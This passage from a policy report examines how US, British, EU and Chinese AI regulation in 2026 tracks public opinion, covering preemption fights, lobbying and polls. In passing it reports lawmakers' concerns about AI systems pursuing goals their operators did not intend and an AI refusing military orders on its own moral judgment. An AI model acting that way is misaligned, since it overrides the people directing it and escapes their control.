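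Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, prioritizes cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals their operators didn't intend. He told a September conference that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits, so Congress could act quickly on both. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told NOTUS that "the longer we wait, the more people get hurt", but his examples were the cost of data centres, chatbots that say dangerous things to children, and the concentration of wealth.

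Politicians who use the word "safety" can want different laws. At a House meeting in April, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might keep the American military from using lethal force because it judged this immoral (Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would require audits to detect discrimination against political views, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. A count of politicians who favour "AI audits" would group her with Obernolte and Trahan, whose auditors would check plans for preventing catastrophes.

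### Whether policy follows opinion

Federal policy has mostly not followed public opinion. In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Independent safety standards and tests draw the largest majorities in polls, but at the federal level they so far exist only in voluntary agreements and unpassed bills. Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. In its March 2026 framework, the administration instead preferred to rely on existing agencies. No federal law slows AI development, although more than half of adults say a slowdown would be good.

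In other areas, policy has matched public opinion more closely. The Senate's 99–1 vote preserved state AI laws, and three large states have passed laws on frontier AI, though California's requires less than the independent testing that most people want. Congress has also acted on narrower harms, passing the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House vote was 409–2.

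Few voters name AI as the issue that matters most to them, so members of Congress risked little by ignoring it. This probably explains part of the gap between public concern about AI and federal action. But states have acted even though there's no sign that AI matters more to voters in state elections.

Party control helps to explain that difference. In many states, one party controls the whole legislature and the governor's office, so it can pass an AI law if it wants one. In Washington, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House through 2026, and both Trump and Johnson resisted new rules. But party control can't be the whole explanation, because a Republican Senate rejected preemption almost unanimously and a Republican co-wrote the main safety bill. The next two years will provide a better test. Party control will look important if a Democratic Congress sends Trump a safety bill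 and he vetoes it, but not if the Democrats never agree on a bill.

Lobbying is a popular explanation, but AI companies and investors have a mixed record in legislatures despite spending heavily on the elections. They lost the Senate vote on preemption, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group asked him to veto it. Companies also want different things. IAPP reports that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on September 9 to ask for mandatory national safety requirements. Lobbying may influence a bill's contents more than whether Congress passes it, but any bills that lobbyists stopped before introduction would leave no public record.

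The dispute over preemption may have hindered federal safety rules more than any lobbyist has, because it divides the people who want them. Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators want federal rules only if they override state laws, 40 want them only if they don't, and 20 want no rules. Eighty legislators support federal rules, yet each version loses by 60 votes to 40. Something like this happened to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The union federation AFL-CIO said it would applaud serious regulation but rejected any limit on states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led the 2024 task force with Obernolte, joined other Democrats in saying the draft couldn't even serve as a basis for discussion.

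Officials might also misjudge what the public wants. They seem to judge well how much voters care about AI, since few senior congressional staff expected it to rank among voters' top issues. They may be worse at judging whether voters view it favorably. When NOTUS asked members whether it had classified them correctly, anxious Democratic staff objected to the label "critical", and about a dozen members ended up in another category. Most polls in 2026 found more negative than positive views of AI, so criticizing it should have been fairly safe politically. The staff may have overestimated how much voters like AI, but they may also have been thinking of donors, or their bosses may have had mixed views. Researchers could test whether legislators misjudge public opinion by asking them to estimate support for safety testing in their districts, then polling those districts.

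### Britain, the European Union and China

British politicians have discussed extreme risks openly, but their government has been slow to legislate. In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety, and the opening speaker thanked members of the campaign group PauseAI for their help (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The same month, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". By July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading a campaign on the subject with the group ControlAI, according to Fortune (2026).

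The British public seems to want stricter AI regulation than its government has offered. Perrigo (2025) made this point in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, based on a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults. According to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured banning AI that is smarter than humans. Yet the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

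British MPs may have shared some of the public's doubts before ministers did. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 108 MPs, 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society (Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023)). Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI (UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023)). Many of those MPs have since been replaced in the 2024 election.

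The European Union has gone further than Britain or the US. In 2024, its parliament approved the AI Act, a broad law on developing, selling and using AI. But the EU has since postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Public opinion doesn't obviously explain either decision. Worry about AI varies widely between member countries, but the same law applies to all of them. Even the less worried Germans preferred safety to innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, so the EU has little reason to think a delay would be popular there.

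China's government both promotes and regulates AI. In July 2026, it introduced rules for AI services that imitate human companions, according to the South China Morning Post (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, July 2026). Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents preferred this kind of regulation, with national rules written by the government. But they may prefer it because it is what they already have, so the match doesn't show that Chinese officials are following public opinion.
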